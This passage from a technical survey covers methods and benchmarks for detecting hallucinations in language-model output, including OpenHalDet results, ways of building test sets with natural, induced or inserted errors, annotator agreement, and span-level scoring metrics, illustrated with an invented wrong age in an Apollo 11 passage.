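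Later benchmarks are designed to be closer to real use. HaluEval-Wild collects real user questions that are likely to make models fail, so the errors are genuine but more frequent than in ordinary use. In SHROOM, people judge whether outputs contain a hallucination. Both benchmarks give little or no information about where an error is or how serious it is. The GPT-3 passages for SelfCheckGPT have more detailed labels, which rate each sentence at one of three levels of accuracy. Where two annotators disagreed, Manakul and colleagues kept the worse label, which slightly raises the measured error rate.

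A cheaper option is to have a language model label the answers. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives GPT-4o-mini the question, any context, a list of acceptable answers and sometimes a list of known wrong ones. The model labels each response as correct, hallucinated or an abstention, and the scoring leaves out abstentions. This works best for short answers with one correct wording. A good answer that the acceptable answers do not cover may be mislabeled, and this risk is greater for a summary than for the name of a capital city.

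### OpenHalDet

OpenHalDet, which appeared in June 2026, compares 16 detectors under the same conditions. Its 17 datasets cover:

- question answering (eight datasets), including TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and questions from HaluEval
- mathematics and code (two each)
- answers from retrieved documents (RAGTruth), summaries, science problems, tool use and multilingual reading (one each)

Four open models wrote new answers for every dataset: Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. Li and colleagues also ran Llama-3.3-70B on seven of the datasets. Every detector saw the same answers, and those that needed samples shared the same five. The following are average AUROCs over all 17 datasets for some of the detectors:

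| Detector | Signal | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Qwen 8B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIND | Activations | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| SAPLMA | Activations | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| PRISM | Activations | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Self-evaluation | Model judges its own answer | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Perplexity | Token probabilities | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| SelfCheckGPT, NLI | Samples | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
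| Semantic entropy | Samples | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Stated confidence | A number the model gives | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.62 |

MIND and SAPLMA did best overall, but the comparison favours the three detectors in the table that use activations, because they trained on labelled examples from the benchmark, while the other five had no training. Access to activations did not guarantee a high score. CCS, which looks for a direction in the activations that separates true from false without using labels to find it, averaged between 0.57 and 0.60.

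Semantic entropy did much worse in OpenHalDet than in the study by Farquhar and colleagues, where it averaged 0.79. OpenHalDet used five samples instead of ten and a different model to group the answers. It also included tasks for which the method was not designed, such as multiple choice. Because the method and tasks differed, the lower figure is not a failed replication.

The rankings did not transfer well between models or tasks. On RAGTruth, PRISM beat MIND by 0.80 to 0.65 when Llama 8B wrote the answers, but lost by 0.60 to 0.79 when Qwen 8B wrote them. With Llama 8B, SAPLMA scored 0.93 on tool use and 0.67 on summaries. No detector reached 0.70 on summaries with any of the four main models. OpenHalDet does not test whether a probe trained on one dataset works on another, which most users would need to know. When Farquhar and colleagues tested this, their trained classifier performed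 worse on unfamiliar datasets.

There are two reasons to be cautious about these results. Li and colleagues use the test labels to choose the direction of each detector's scores, so an AUROC of 0.45 becomes 0.55. Some test sets are also tiny. The code dataset HumanEval had 33 test answers for Llama 3B, and SelfCheckGPT's AUROC of 0.53 on them had a 95% confidence interval from 0.31 to 0.76.

### Errors that a model repeats

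If all ten samples give Armstrong's age as 39, the semantic entropy is zero and the wrong answer appears as reliable as a correct one. Farquhar and colleagues accept this limit. They designed their method to detect what they call confabulations, errors that change from one attempt to the next, not errors that a model learned from its training data.

Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, show that a model can make the same error repeatedly even when it has the facts it needs. Their example asks whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart was associated with Warner Bros. Records but not with the All-Stars. The answer is Stewart, but the model picks Clapton, perhaps because it associates Clapton more strongly with the record label. Their detector removes the most influential keyword from the question and checks how the model's preference changes. It reached an AUROC of 0.91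 on questions of this kind, but it needs two candidate answers to compare, and open-ended questions don't provide them.

OpenHalDet gives some indication of how much consistent errors matter. TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions, which models may have learned as facts, while TriviaQA asks ordinary trivia questions. Averaged over the four main models, the AUROCs are:

| Detector | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
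|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT, NLI | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Perplexity | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| MIND | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| SAPLMA | 0.87 | 0.78 |

The methods based on samples or probabilities lose 0.16 to 0.20 in AUROC, and the trained probes lose about 0.10. This fits the objection, but the two datasets differ in other ways, and TruthfulQA's test set is small. AUROC also doesn't measure the miss rate. A direct measure would be the share of wrong answers that the model repeated in every sample, because any detector that relies only on disagreement between samples would miss all of them. OpenHalDet does not report this share.

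Farquhar and colleagues reply that confabulations made up a large part of the errors in their tests. The classifier they trained could in principle also detect consistent errors, yet semantic entropy did better. This is weak evidence, since the classifier may have been poor. The evidence also comes from 2023 models, and newer models may make a different mix of errors.

The stronger reply is that these methods need no source, so they can screen answers on subjects where a search finds nothing. Some are also very fast. In OpenHalDet's timing test, perplexity took 4.5 seconds for 100 answers, compared with 441 seconds for SelfCheckGPT with NLI and 444 for semantic entropy. Most of that difference is the time needed to generate five more answers. For long answers, sampling takes more time as the number of claims grows. Even with one question per claim, the eight claims in the Apollo passage would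 need 24 new answers. An evaluator can save time by using a fast score to decide which claims to check against evidence, although this would still miss errors that the model makes consistently.

Probes take little compute to run, but they need many labelled examples for training. The efficiency test used at most 100 examples from each of four datasets, about 60 of them for training. SAPLMA's average AUROC was 0.58, compared with 0.72 on the same four datasets in the full benchmark. The size of that gap is uncertain because there were so few test examples.

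### A wrong age in someone else's text

If a person wrote the Apollo passage, there is no model to sample again and no record of token probabilities. A second model can read the passage, but that model's signals reflect what it has learned, not whether the writer was guessing. Belikova and Rykov note that some probes can work through a second model, while uncertainty scores generally need the model that wrote the text.

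Token probabilities are the least promising option. The second model might assign a low probability to "39" after Armstrong's name, but it might assign an even lower one to an unusual phrase. When Manakul and colleagues used LLaMA-30B's least expected token in each sentence to rate GPT-3's passages, the ratings had a correlation of −0.23 with human judgements, so they tended to rank the passages in the wrong order.

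Sampling can work if the second model knows the answer. An evaluator could turn the claim into a question about Armstrong's age at the landing and ask the model three times. Three answers of 38 would contradict the passage. Semantic entropy would be the wrong score, however. The three answers and the original claim would form groups of 3 and 1, with an entropy of 0.56. If the model guessed differently each time about a true but obscure claim, the guesses and the claim would form four groups and score 1.39, so the true claim would look more suspicious than the false age. Counting contradictions avoids part of this problem because the evaluator can also require the three answers to agree with each other.

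Even then, the result is a doubtful claim rather than a specific span of text. The passage contains "39" twice, so another step has to match the claim to the right characters. SelfCheckGPT's usual output is coarser and would flag the whole second sentence, though most of it is true. Detectors trained on marked spans return the position directly.

A second model's memory can't show whether a claim is faithful to a supplied source. If the claim and the source both give the figure as 39 but the second model answers 38 three times, those answers would count against the claim even though it matches the source.

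## Building a test set of small errors in passages

To test whether a detector can find small errors like the wrong "39" in the Apollo passage, an evaluator needs many passages with the errors already marked. These errors can be natural (a model made them in normal use), induced (a model made them because someone gave it hard conditions), or inserted (someone wrote them into correct text).

### Natural, induced and inserted errors

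An Apollo test set could use natural, induced or inserted errors. To collect natural errors, an evaluator would ask several models to summarize the source text, then pay people to mark the mistakes. To induce errors, the evaluator would ask the models about the mission without showing them the source, then compare their answers with it. To insert an error, the evaluator would change Armstrong's age from 38 to 39 in a correct passage, and would know from the start where the error is.

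The main datasets differ a great deal in size and in how often their examples contain errors:

| Dataset | Errors | Labelled examples | Languages | Who marked the errors | Examples with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | Natural | 17,790 | English | People | 43% |
| Mu-SHROOM | Natural | 2,401 | 14 | People | Varies by language |
| FAVABench | Natural | About 1,000 | English | People | 60–70%, depending on the model |
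| FINAL | Natural | 1,405 | English | People, with suggestions from a model | 80% |
| PsiloQA | Induced | 70,044 | 14 | GPT-4o | About 80% |
| ToolHACE | Mostly inserted | 48,741 | English | Mostly the editing program | 56% |

Only the RAGTruth and FAVABench figures are much use for estimating how often models make errors, and those models date from 2023. The share of errors in the last three sets was largely a design choice.

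Natural errors are the most realistic but the slowest to collect. For RAGTruth, six models each responded to 2,965 inputs, which were everyday questions with retrieved passages, data about restaurants and bars, and news articles. Two annotators, paid $25 an hour, marked the spans containing errors in each response, and a third reviewed it if they differed considerably. Niu and colleagues found errors in 66% of Mistral-7B's responses but only 14% of GPT-4's, and the four open models produced 93% of the marked spans. A high score on RAGTruth therefore mainly shows that a detector can find the mistakes of open models from 2023.

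Natural errors also become more expensive to find as models improve. For FAVABench, Mishra and colleagues paid $3.50 for each annotation of a response, or $7 for two. Since 59.8% of ChatGPT's responses contained an error, finding a response with an error cost about $12. If a newer model made errors in only 2% of its responses, finding one with an error would cost $350.

Mu-SHROOM, a multilingual shared task from 2025, covers natural errors from 38 models, but its test set has only about 100 to 150 answers per language. A percentage measured on 100 answers has a margin of error of up to 10 points either way, so small differences between languages mean little.

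Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Lie, We Learn*, describe how they induced errors for PsiloQA by withholding the passage that a model needed:

1. GPT-4o reads a Wikipedia passage and writes three questions of different difficulty, each with an answer.
2. Another model answers the questions without seeing the passage. The dataset includes answers from 24 models.
3. GPT-4o compares each answer with the passage and with its own answer, and marks the words that disagree.
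4. Filters remove refusals, questions of opinion, questions that make no sense without the passage, and answers with faulty markings.

The GPT-4o labelling cost an estimated $535, or less than a cent per example. Rykov and colleagues estimate that labelling RAGTruth's question-answering part cost roughly $3,000, but this is probably too low. At $25 an hour, $3,000 would give each annotator only 36 seconds to read and mark an answer of about 119 words.

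PsiloQA's errors come from failed recall, because the models answered without the passage. The dataset therefore lacks errors from misreading a passage, which are common when a model summarises a document. The answers are easier to mark than most long texts, since the majority contain exactly one wrong span and most spans are shorter than five words. GPT-4o wrote the questions, reference answers and labels, so if it misinterpreted a passage, the mistake could affect all three.

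Inserted errors are easy to make and their exact positions are known, but they may not resemble the errors that models make. As with HaluEval, a detector may also learn to recognise text that a model wrote to be false. *ToolHACE* instead describes making a single edit to an existing example. Its examples are answers that a model bases on a tool's output. In one, a colour converter returns red, green and blue values of 184, 147 and 115, and the answer repeats them. Changing the tool's output to 95, 72 and 54 makes the unchanged answer wrong.

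The same edit would work on a correct Apollo passage. If an evaluator changed Armstrong's age in the source to 39, the passage's "38" would count as an error even though it is true. Such an example tests only faithfulness to the source, and a detector that relies on its memory of Armstrong's age would miss the error.

Edits to the answer need more care. In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into human reviews of scientific papers. They matched each type of error to a suitable sentence, so a false number would go into a comment on experiments, not one on writing style. A model then compared each edited sentence with the original and discarded edits that had not changed the meaning. A detector trained only on these edits found every error that experts had marked in authentic reviews. This is encouraging, but it measures only recall, so it doesn't show how often the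 detector raises false alarms.

### Types of error

RAGTruth sorts errors in two ways. A conflict contradicts the source, while baseless information adds something the source does not support. Either can be evident, meaning that it is easy to check, or subtle, meaning that a reader has to think about what the wording implies. The following examples are invented, and they assume that the Apollo source describes Armstrong and Aldrin as "part of" the mission and does not mention Michael Collins:

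| | Evident | Subtle |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Armstrong was 39 | Armstrong and Aldrin led the mission |
| Baseless information | Collins stayed in lunar orbit | Armstrong was proud to be first |

A detector can confirm a conflict by finding only the sentence in the source that disagrees, but to confirm that information is baseless, it has to establish that nothing in the source supports it. Niu and colleagues' trained detector caught a larger share of the evident errors than of the subtle ones.

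Baseless information was much more common than conflict in RAGTruth, especially in answers to questions. FAVABench shows the opposite. Its annotators checked open-ended answers against web documents and sorted the errors into six types. The last column gives each type's share of the errors by Llama 2 70B:

| Type | What is wrong | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | One name, date or similar detail | 55.7% |
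| Relation | A verb, preposition or adjective linking the details | 2.8% |
| Sentence | The whole statement contradicts the evidence | 19.9% |
| Invented | The thing described does not exist | 9.5% |
| Subjective | An opinion that many people would not share | 5.8% |
| Unverifiable | No evidence supports or contradicts the statement | 6.3% |

The first three types are contradictions, and together they make up 78% of the errors. The choice of evidence probably explains much of the difference from RAGTruth. A short document leaves out most facts, so a false statement checked against it often counts as baseless, while a web search is more likely to find a page that contradicts the statement.

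Inserted errors can have a very different mix of types from the errors models make on their own. Besides FAVABench, Mishra and colleagues made a training set of 35,074 examples, in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 inserted the six types in almost equal numbers, about 15% each. Relation errors are about five times as common in this training set as in Llama 2 70B's answers. Rykov and colleagues list FAVABench as synthetic, but they seem to confuse it with the training set.

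ToolHACE's designers compared their inserted errors with 2,155 hallucinated responses from small open models:

| Type | Inserted | Natural |
|---|---|---|
| Adds unsupported information | 35.0% | 29.8% |
| Offers or claims an action that no tool can perform | 32.2% | 23.3% |
| Leaves out information the user needed | 22.2% | 32.7% |
| Contradicts the tool's output | 10.6% | 14.2% |

They call the two distributions closely aligned, but this overstates the match, because omissions are the most common natural error and only the third most common inserted one. Even if the shares were similar, errors inserted by a program could still be easier to spot than natural errors of the same type.

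A test set should have a separate category for true information that the source does not support. Peisakhovsky and colleagues give the example of a source that says a Japanese spacecraft landed on "an asteroid" and a summary that names the asteroid as Ryugu. The name is correct but does not follow from the source. Such additions were the most common errors that the models in their study missed. When people replaced the true details with false ones, such as the name of a different asteroid, the detector caught 88.1% of them. It had apparently accepted the true details because they matched what it had learned in training.

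A test set made by inserting false statements would not reveal this weakness. One remedy is to delete facts from the source and leave the answer unchanged, as ToolHACE does for some examples. Deleting the launch date from the Apollo source, for instance, would leave "16 July 1969" in the answer true but unsupported.

Whether some statements count as errors depends entirely on the annotation rules. RAGTruth's business records sometimes leave a field empty, and some models read an empty WiFi field as "no WiFi". The RAGTruth annotators marked this as baseless information and tagged it separately, as they did with details that might be true. Rules also differ on opinions. FAVABench counts "Lionel Messi is the best soccer player in the world" as an error, while a study of hotel advertising accepted "a local gem" because readers expect such praise. A detector tuned to one of these rules will lose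 points under the other.

### What annotators disagree about

Suppose one annotator marks "39" in the Apollo passage and another marks "Neil Armstrong, 39". They have found the same error and would agree that the passage contains a hallucination, but their spans share only 2 of 18 characters, so their IoU is 0.11. Both choices are reasonable, because the first annotator marked the words an editor should change and the second marked the words that make up the false statement.

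*Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023) reports the same pattern among real annotators, who generally agreed on what a model had made up, such as a restaurant's rating, but varied in where they started and ended the span.

Some errors have no single smallest correction. In an example from RAGTruth, the source recommends a 3D ultrasound between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for good pictures and between 24 and 30 weeks for the best ones. The answer recommends 20 to 32 weeks for the best pictures. An editor could change the numbers or change "best" to "good". The annotators marked the whole phrase, "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures", but a detector that marked only the numbers would have found the same mistake.

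People also disagree about whether there is an error at all. *SemEval-2024 Shared Task 6* (2024), the report on the SHROOM data, found that annotators were divided on many outputs, and that outputs nearly everyone called hallucinations were the rarest. It explains that nearly all annotators would give each output the same label if hallucinations were clear-cut. Each output had only a few annotators, so a larger group might have agreed more often.

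Several datasets report agreement between annotators:

| Data | What the annotators had to agree on | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | Whether the answer contains an error | 91.8% |
| RAGTruth | Spans | 78.8% |
| FAVABench | Whether the sentence contains an error | 75.1% |
| FAVABench | The exact type of error | 60.3% |
| PsiloQA, 100 English answers | Characters marked (IoU) | 76.8% |
| Hotel highlights | Overlapping spans (F1) | 28–34% |
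| Hotel highlights | Overlapping spans of the same type (F1) | 11–20% |

The datasets use different measures of agreement, so they are not directly comparable. In each dataset with two rows, agreement is lower when annotators have to agree on more detail. Mu-SHROOM's annotators also disagreed a good deal about spans.

The hotel figures come from Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*. They asked 124 crowd workers to check short advertising lines, or highlights, against hotel descriptions. Two workers marked each of 496 pairs, at a cost of almost £800 including pilot studies. The low agreement partly reflects careless work. Only 24% of the workers passed two checks with deliberately obvious errors; one error was praise for the view of the Hudson River from a hotel in Dubai. When experts reviewed 60 of the marked spans, 32 contained no real error. Workers seem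 to have marked information they could not find quickly in a long description.

The same researchers later released *HotelCheckSpan* (Schmidtova, Dusek and Mahamood, 2026), a dataset of hotel summaries with spans marked as incorrect, misleading or not checkable. They warn that agreement on whole examples can hide disagreement about the spans. A dataset that reports only agreement on whole examples therefore gives little assurance that its spans are marked reliably.

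High agreement can also mean that the annotators had an easy task. For *HalluVerse25* (2025), a set of edited sentences in English, Arabic and Turkish, two native speakers of each language saw the original sentence next to the edited one. Their Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was between 0.72 and 0.81. Comparing two versions of a sentence is much easier than a detector's task of finding an error in a text that may not contain one.

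The reference also depends on how the annotators' marks are combined. If two people mark "39" and a third marks "Neil Armstrong, 39", a majority vote gives 2 characters, while taking every character that anyone marked gives 18. Rykov and colleagues used the second method when they compared people's marks with GPT-4o's, and the IoU was 71.0%. Users can choose either method if a dataset includes each annotator's marks separately.

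### Describing errors in words

FINAL, a benchmark of news summaries by Peisakhovsky and colleagues, uses written descriptions of errors instead of marked spans, which avoids the problem of deciding where a span starts and ends. The description of the Apollo error would be "The passage says Armstrong was 39, but the source says he was 38." Descriptions can also record errors that are hard to mark as spans, such as a date attached to the wrong event.

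The summaries came from DeFacto, an existing dataset in which people had explained what was wrong with each summary. Peisakhovsky and colleagues selected 1,150 summaries labelled inconsistent and 500 labelled consistent, and revised the labels themselves in two phases:

1. They turned each explanation into a list of separate errors. A quarter of the explanations needed no change and about half only needed splitting. The rest were harder, for instance because they were vague or mistaken. The researchers dropped 64 summaries that were almost entirely made up.
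2. A language model suggested as many further errors as it could find, and a person accepted or rejected each suggestion.

The second phase found errors in 128 of the 500 summaries labelled consistent. It also raised the total number of recorded errors from 1,627 to 2,131, an increase of 31%. Under the old labels, a detector's correct detections of the 504 missing errors would have counted as false alarms. Suppose a detector found 1,000 of the original errors and 300 of the new ones, and made no real false alarms. Its precision would be 1,000/1,300 = 0.77 with the old labels and 1.00 with the new ones. Its recall would be 0.61 in both cases.

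The revised labels still leave out any error that the original annotators, the researchers and the model all missed. The researchers also removed 181 summaries they could not reach a decision on, which makes the scores more reliable but excludes some of the hard cases that a detector would face in use. Two annotators checked 150 examples from the second phase and agreed on 88% of their judgements, with a kappa of 0.73.

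Descriptions are harder to score than spans because a script can compare two spans by their positions, but a person or language model has to read two descriptions to decide whether they refer to the same error. FINAL uses GPT-4o to match a detector's descriptions with the reference list. Measured against human matching, GPT-4o had a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.92.

GPT-4o's missed matches and false matches partly cancel out. Suppose a detector returns 90 descriptions and 60 of them match one of 100 reference errors. Its true F1 is 2 × 60/(90 + 100) = 0.63. GPT-4o would find about 55 of the 60 matches and add about 3 false ones, which gives 58 matches and an F1 of 0.61. A gap of two points between detectors could therefore come from matching errors alone, especially if GPT-4o matches some writing styles more easily than others. Changing the judge would also change the scores. A detector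 that returns only spans would need substantial adaptation to be scored this way.

The published results are now mainly of historical interest. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, had the highest F1 without outside help, at 0.67. The models often reported facts that a summary had left out, although the prompt asked only about facts in the summary. Evaluators who prompt a newer model should check for the same mistake.

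### Shortcuts in inserted errors

A shortcut is a pattern in the data that lets a detector predict the label without checking the facts. ToolHACE had several before its designers corrected them. In one class of error, the answer offers an action that no available tool can perform, such as booking a table. In the first version, 99% of the examples in this class ended with a sentence beginning "Would you like", so a detector could have found nearly all of them by looking for those three words.

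The designers replaced these endings with other wording and recalculated the span positions. They also added similar offers to correct answers and gave those examples tools that could carry out the offers. The second fix matters more because, without it, a detector could learn to treat any offer as an error, however it is phrased.

Two other classes were recognizable by length, since answers with unsupported additions were longer than correct ones and answers with omissions were shorter. Cutting or padding the answers would have created new signs of editing, so the designers instead made correct twins, which have exactly the same answer but a different context. For a long answer with unsupported claims, a model extended the tool's output until it supported them. For an answer that was too short, the model trimmed both the request and the tool's output until the answer left nothing out.

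A twin of the Apollo example would keep "Neil Armstrong, 39" in the answer and change his age in the source to 39. If every answer in a test set appeared once as an error and once as a correct answer, a detector that ignored the source would be right only half the time. Twins can still give detectors a new shortcut, because the model that extends the tool's output may leave traces of its own style there.

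The training and test sets can also overlap. Many of the original dialogues produced both a correct and a hallucinated example, so a detector might have been trained on one and tested on the other. The designers removed every training example whose dialogue appeared in the test set. They also standardised typographic characters such as curly quotation marks, because these can reveal which model wrote a text.

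Ten people also reviewed 50 ToolHACE examples each and agreed with the labels in 90% to 97% of cases, depending on the class. Such a review can find wrong labels but is not suited to finding shortcuts. An example whose ending gives away the label can still be labeled correctly, and the pattern shows only when someone compares many examples.

### Checking a set before use

The following checks take a few days for a set of ordinary size, and they apply to a new set or a published one:

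1. **Write down the rules.** State which evidence counts, and whether true additions, opinions and omissions are errors. Include a rule for boundaries, such as marking the fewest words that an editor would have to change.
2. **Look for missed errors.** Have a model suggest errors in at least 50 examples labelled correct, and have a person judge each suggestion. If the result is anywhere near the 128 in 500 that FINAL's researchers found, correct the labels before using the set.
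3. **Measure agreement without hints.** Ask two people to mark the same 100 examples without seeing the existing labels or the original text. Report their agreement on whole answers and on spans separately.
4. **Test the positions.** Extract the text between each recorded start and end, and confirm that it matches the marked words. Edits and changes of character encoding often shift positions.
5. **Try to cheat.** Train a simple classifier on the length of the answer, its last few words and its punctuation, without the source. If it beats guessing by a clear margin, find the pattern and repair it. Then repeat the test on the source alone.
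6. **Search for shared material.** Make sure that no source text appears in both the training and test sets, even with a different answer.
7. **Add natural errors.** Collect answers from the models that the detector will check in practice, mark the errors by hand, and compare their types and frequency with the rest of the set. Report the detector's score on these answers separately.

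## Scoring the spans a detector marks

A detector that marks "Neil Armstrong, 39" in the Apollo passage has found the error, even if the gold annotation is only "39". Its score for that passage can be anything from 0 to 1, depending on the metric. The score for a whole test set also depends on how the evaluator averages the passage scores and how it scores passages with no errors.

### Comparing two sets of spans

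Exact-match F1 counts a marked span as correct only if its start and end both match those of a gold span. Precision is the share of marked spans with an exact match, and recall is the share of gold spans with one.

A looser version accepts a match if the IoU of the two spans reaches a threshold, such as 0.75. IoU is the number of characters the two spans share divided by the number covered by at least one of them. A fixed threshold is much stricter for short spans. A detector can mark an 18-character gold span plus six extra characters and still reach 0.75, since 18/24 = 0.75. If the gold span is "39", adding just the comma after it lowers the IoU to 2/3, and the match fails.

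Character F1 and character IoU do not pair up spans at all. They compare the set of marked characters, P, with the set of gold characters, G:

- Precision is |P ∩ G| / |P| and recall is |P ∩ G| / |G|.
- F1 is 2|P ∩ G| / (|P| + |G|).
- IoU is |P ∩ G| / |P ∪ G|.

Span Coverage F1, which Belikova and Rykov proposed in October 2026, counts spans again but checks only whether a marked span lies inside a gold one. Its precision is the share of marked spans that lie entirely within a gold span. Its recall is the share of gold spans that contain at least one complete marked span.

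The Apollo passage shows how far these metrics can differ:

| Metric | Gold "39", marked "Neil Armstrong, 39" | Gold "Neil Armstrong, 39", marked "39" | Gold "Neil Armstrong, 39", marked "Neil Armstrong" and "39" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-match F1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F1 with matches at IoU ≥ 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Character IoU | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| Character F1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| Span Coverage F1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

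The second case swaps the detector's and the annotator's spans from the first. Character precision and recall therefore swap too (0.11 and 1.00), and F1 stays at 0.20. Coverage is the only other score that changes, from 0 to 1, because it counts a marked span that is too narrow but not one that is too wide. In the last case, the detector marks 16 of the 18 gold characters in two pieces. "Neil Armstrong" has an IoU of 14/18 = 0.78 with the gold span and counts as a match, which leaves "39" as a false positive.

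Character-level scores give long errors more weight. Suppose a passage contains two errors, a wrong two-character age and an invented 40-character clause, and the detector marks only the clause. Its character recall is 40/42 = 0.95, although it missed the age. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* describes a partial-credit F1 that gives each span equal weight. Recall is the share of each gold span that the detector marked, averaged over the gold spans. Precision is the share of each marked span that overlaps gold spans, averaged over the marked spans. In this example, recall would be (1 + 0)/2 = 0.50.

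The loosest rule counts any overlap as a match. Huang and Lane used it to analyse the errors of GPT-5-mini when prompted to find hallucinations. The model marked at least part of 7,542 of the 10,066 gold spans, or 74.9%. But on average, the spans that were too long had 23 extra words, and those that were too short left out 31. An overlap therefore shows that the model marked roughly the right area, but an editor would still have to find the error.

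F1 also depends on the unit used to compare spans. In the first case in the table, it is 0.20 by characters, 0.50 by words, because only one of the three marked words is wrong, and 1.00 by sentences, because both spans fall in the second sentence. In a similar example from Belikova and Rykov, one prediction scores between 0.27 and 1.00 depending on whether the annotation and metric use characters, words, entities or sentences.

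### Belikova and Rykov's experiment

Belikova and Rykov examined how much these choices matter with real annotations, using the English test set of Mu-SHROOM, which keeps every annotator's marks. It has 154 examples and 1,665 sets of spans, or about 11 annotators per example. They compared pairs of annotators who had both marked something, but not exactly the same characters. In 1,403 of the 6,280 pairs (22.3%), one annotator's spans lay inside the other's and both had marked the same number of separate spans.

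Belikova and Rykov used human annotations in place of detector output. They took one annotator's spans at a time as the prediction and built the gold reference from the other annotators' spans. One version of the reference kept the characters that more than half of the other annotators had marked, and the other kept every character that any of them had marked. The remaining columns below cover special cases. In "nested", the annotator's spans lay strictly inside the wider reference (376 cases). In "partial overlap", the spans and the reference overlapped, but neither contained the other. In "one character", the prediction was a single character from each gold span.

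| Metric | Majority reference | Any-annotator reference | Nested | Partial overlap | One character |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-match F1 | 0.288 | 0.071 | 0.032 | 0.028 | 0.014 |
| Character F1 | 0.653 | 0.568 | 0.605 | 0.664 | 0.057 |
| Character IoU | 0.561 | 0.462 | 0.503 | 0.551 | 0.031 |
| DetEval-1D | 0.574 | 0.239 | 0.281 | 0.406 | 0.014 |
| CLEval-1D | 0.626 | 0.559 | 0.605 | 0.650 | 0.057 |
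| Span Coverage F1 | 0.410 | 0.750 | 1.000 | 0.347 | 1.000 |

DetEval-1D and CLEval-1D adapt metrics for scoring text detection in images. DetEval-1D accepts a match if the marked span covers at least 80% of the gold span and at least 40% of the marked span lies inside the gold span. It gives partial credit when either the detector or the gold annotation splits a span that the other leaves whole. CLEval-1D counts covered characters and deducts one for each extra piece when a span is split.

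The majority column gives a rough idea of the score to expect from a detector. An annotator's spans had an average IoU of 0.56 with the majority of the other annotators, so a detector that scores 0.56 on this data agrees with the annotators about as well as they agree with each other. Exact-match F1 between annotators was only 0.29, so it is a poor metric for annotations like these.

Moving to the wider reference lowered every score except coverage, which rose from 0.410 to 0.750. Coverage rose because a larger gold span contains more predictions, so the rise is not evidence that it is a better metric. The 1.000 in the nested column also follows from the definition. Coverage suits annotations that outline a region containing the error. It works badly for annotations that mark the fewest words an editor would have to change, because any predicted span with one extra word then counts as a miss.

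The predictions in the one-character test contained only 3.1% of the gold characters on average but earned full coverage scores, which shows the main weakness of coverage. A detector trained to maximise coverage could end up marking a single letter per error. Belikova and Rykov therefore recommend reporting coverage together with character F1 or IoU. High coverage with a low IoU means that the detector finds the errors but marks too little of each.

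### Scores for detectors that return probabilities

Some detectors give every word or character a probability of being wrong. An evaluator can choose a threshold and score the resulting spans, or use a metric that needs no threshold.

To compute average precision, the evaluator ranks all the words by score, calculates the precision of the list down to each wrong word, and averages these values. Suppose a detector gives its highest score in the Apollo passage to Aldrin's "39" and its second highest to Armstrong's, the only wrong word. Precision at that word is 1/2, so the average precision is 0.50. The AUROC is 0.97, since the wrong word outscores 32 of the 33 correct ones. Average precision is more informative when errors are rare. In the question-answering part of RAGTruth, about 5% of the words are hallucinated, so random scores would give an average precision of about 0.05 but an AUROC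 of 0.5. Huang and Lane used neither metric because several of the detectors they tested return spans without scores.

The SHROOM tasks, a series of public competitions, compare the probability a detector gives each character with the share of annotators who marked it. Vázquez, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the latest task, which covered answers about images in four languages, in *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026*. They calculate the Spearman correlation between the probabilities and the shares for each answer, then average over the answers. A Spearman correlation compares only the order of the values and is 1 if the orders are identical.

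Take the earlier case in which two annotators mark "39" and a third marks "Neil Armstrong, 39". The gold value is 1 for the two characters of "39", 1/3 for the other 16 characters and 0 for the rest of the passage. Two detectors that each give all their marked characters the same probability would score as follows:

| What the detector marks | Correlation | IoU, any-annotator reference | IoU, majority reference |
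|---|---|---|---|
| "39" | 0.35 | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| "Neil Armstrong, 39" | 0.999 | 1.00 | 0.11 |

The wider span gets a much higher correlation, although only one annotator chose it. This is because most characters in the passage tie at zero, so the correlation depends mainly on whether the detector separates the characters that someone marked from those that nobody marked.

The two IoU columns come from two editions of the competition. Mu-SHROOM (2025) kept only characters with a gold value above 0.5, while the formula for SHROOM-Visions (2026) keeps any character with a gold value above 0. IoU scores from the two editions are therefore not comparable, even apart from the change of subject. The SHROOM-Visions formula also treats any predicted probability above 0 as a mark, so a detector that gives every character a nonzero probability is counted as marking the whole answer.

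Vázquez and colleagues say the correlation rewards well-calibrated confidence, and *Sckwoky at SHROOM-Visions* (2026), by one of the competing teams, also describes it as a measure of calibration. Calibration normally means that about 70% of the characters given a probability of 0.7 are wrong, which a rank correlation does not test. For example, a detector that gave "39" a probability of 0.02 and the other 16 characters 0.01 would have a perfect correlation with the gold values above.

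SHROOM-Visions has a second correlation that also requires the right type of error, such as a miscount or misread text. The best results, averaged over the four languages, were 0.58 for the plain correlation, 0.46 for the correlation with types and 0.51 for IoU. One English entry fell from 0.46 to 0.22 when error types counted, so it located errors fairly well but usually misclassified them.

### Averages of F1 and IoU

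For a single passage, F1 and IoU carry the same information. The number of marked characters plus the number of gold characters equals the number in either set plus the number in both, because the sum counts the shared characters twice. Dividing the top and bottom of the F1 formula by |P ∪ G| then gives:

F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU)

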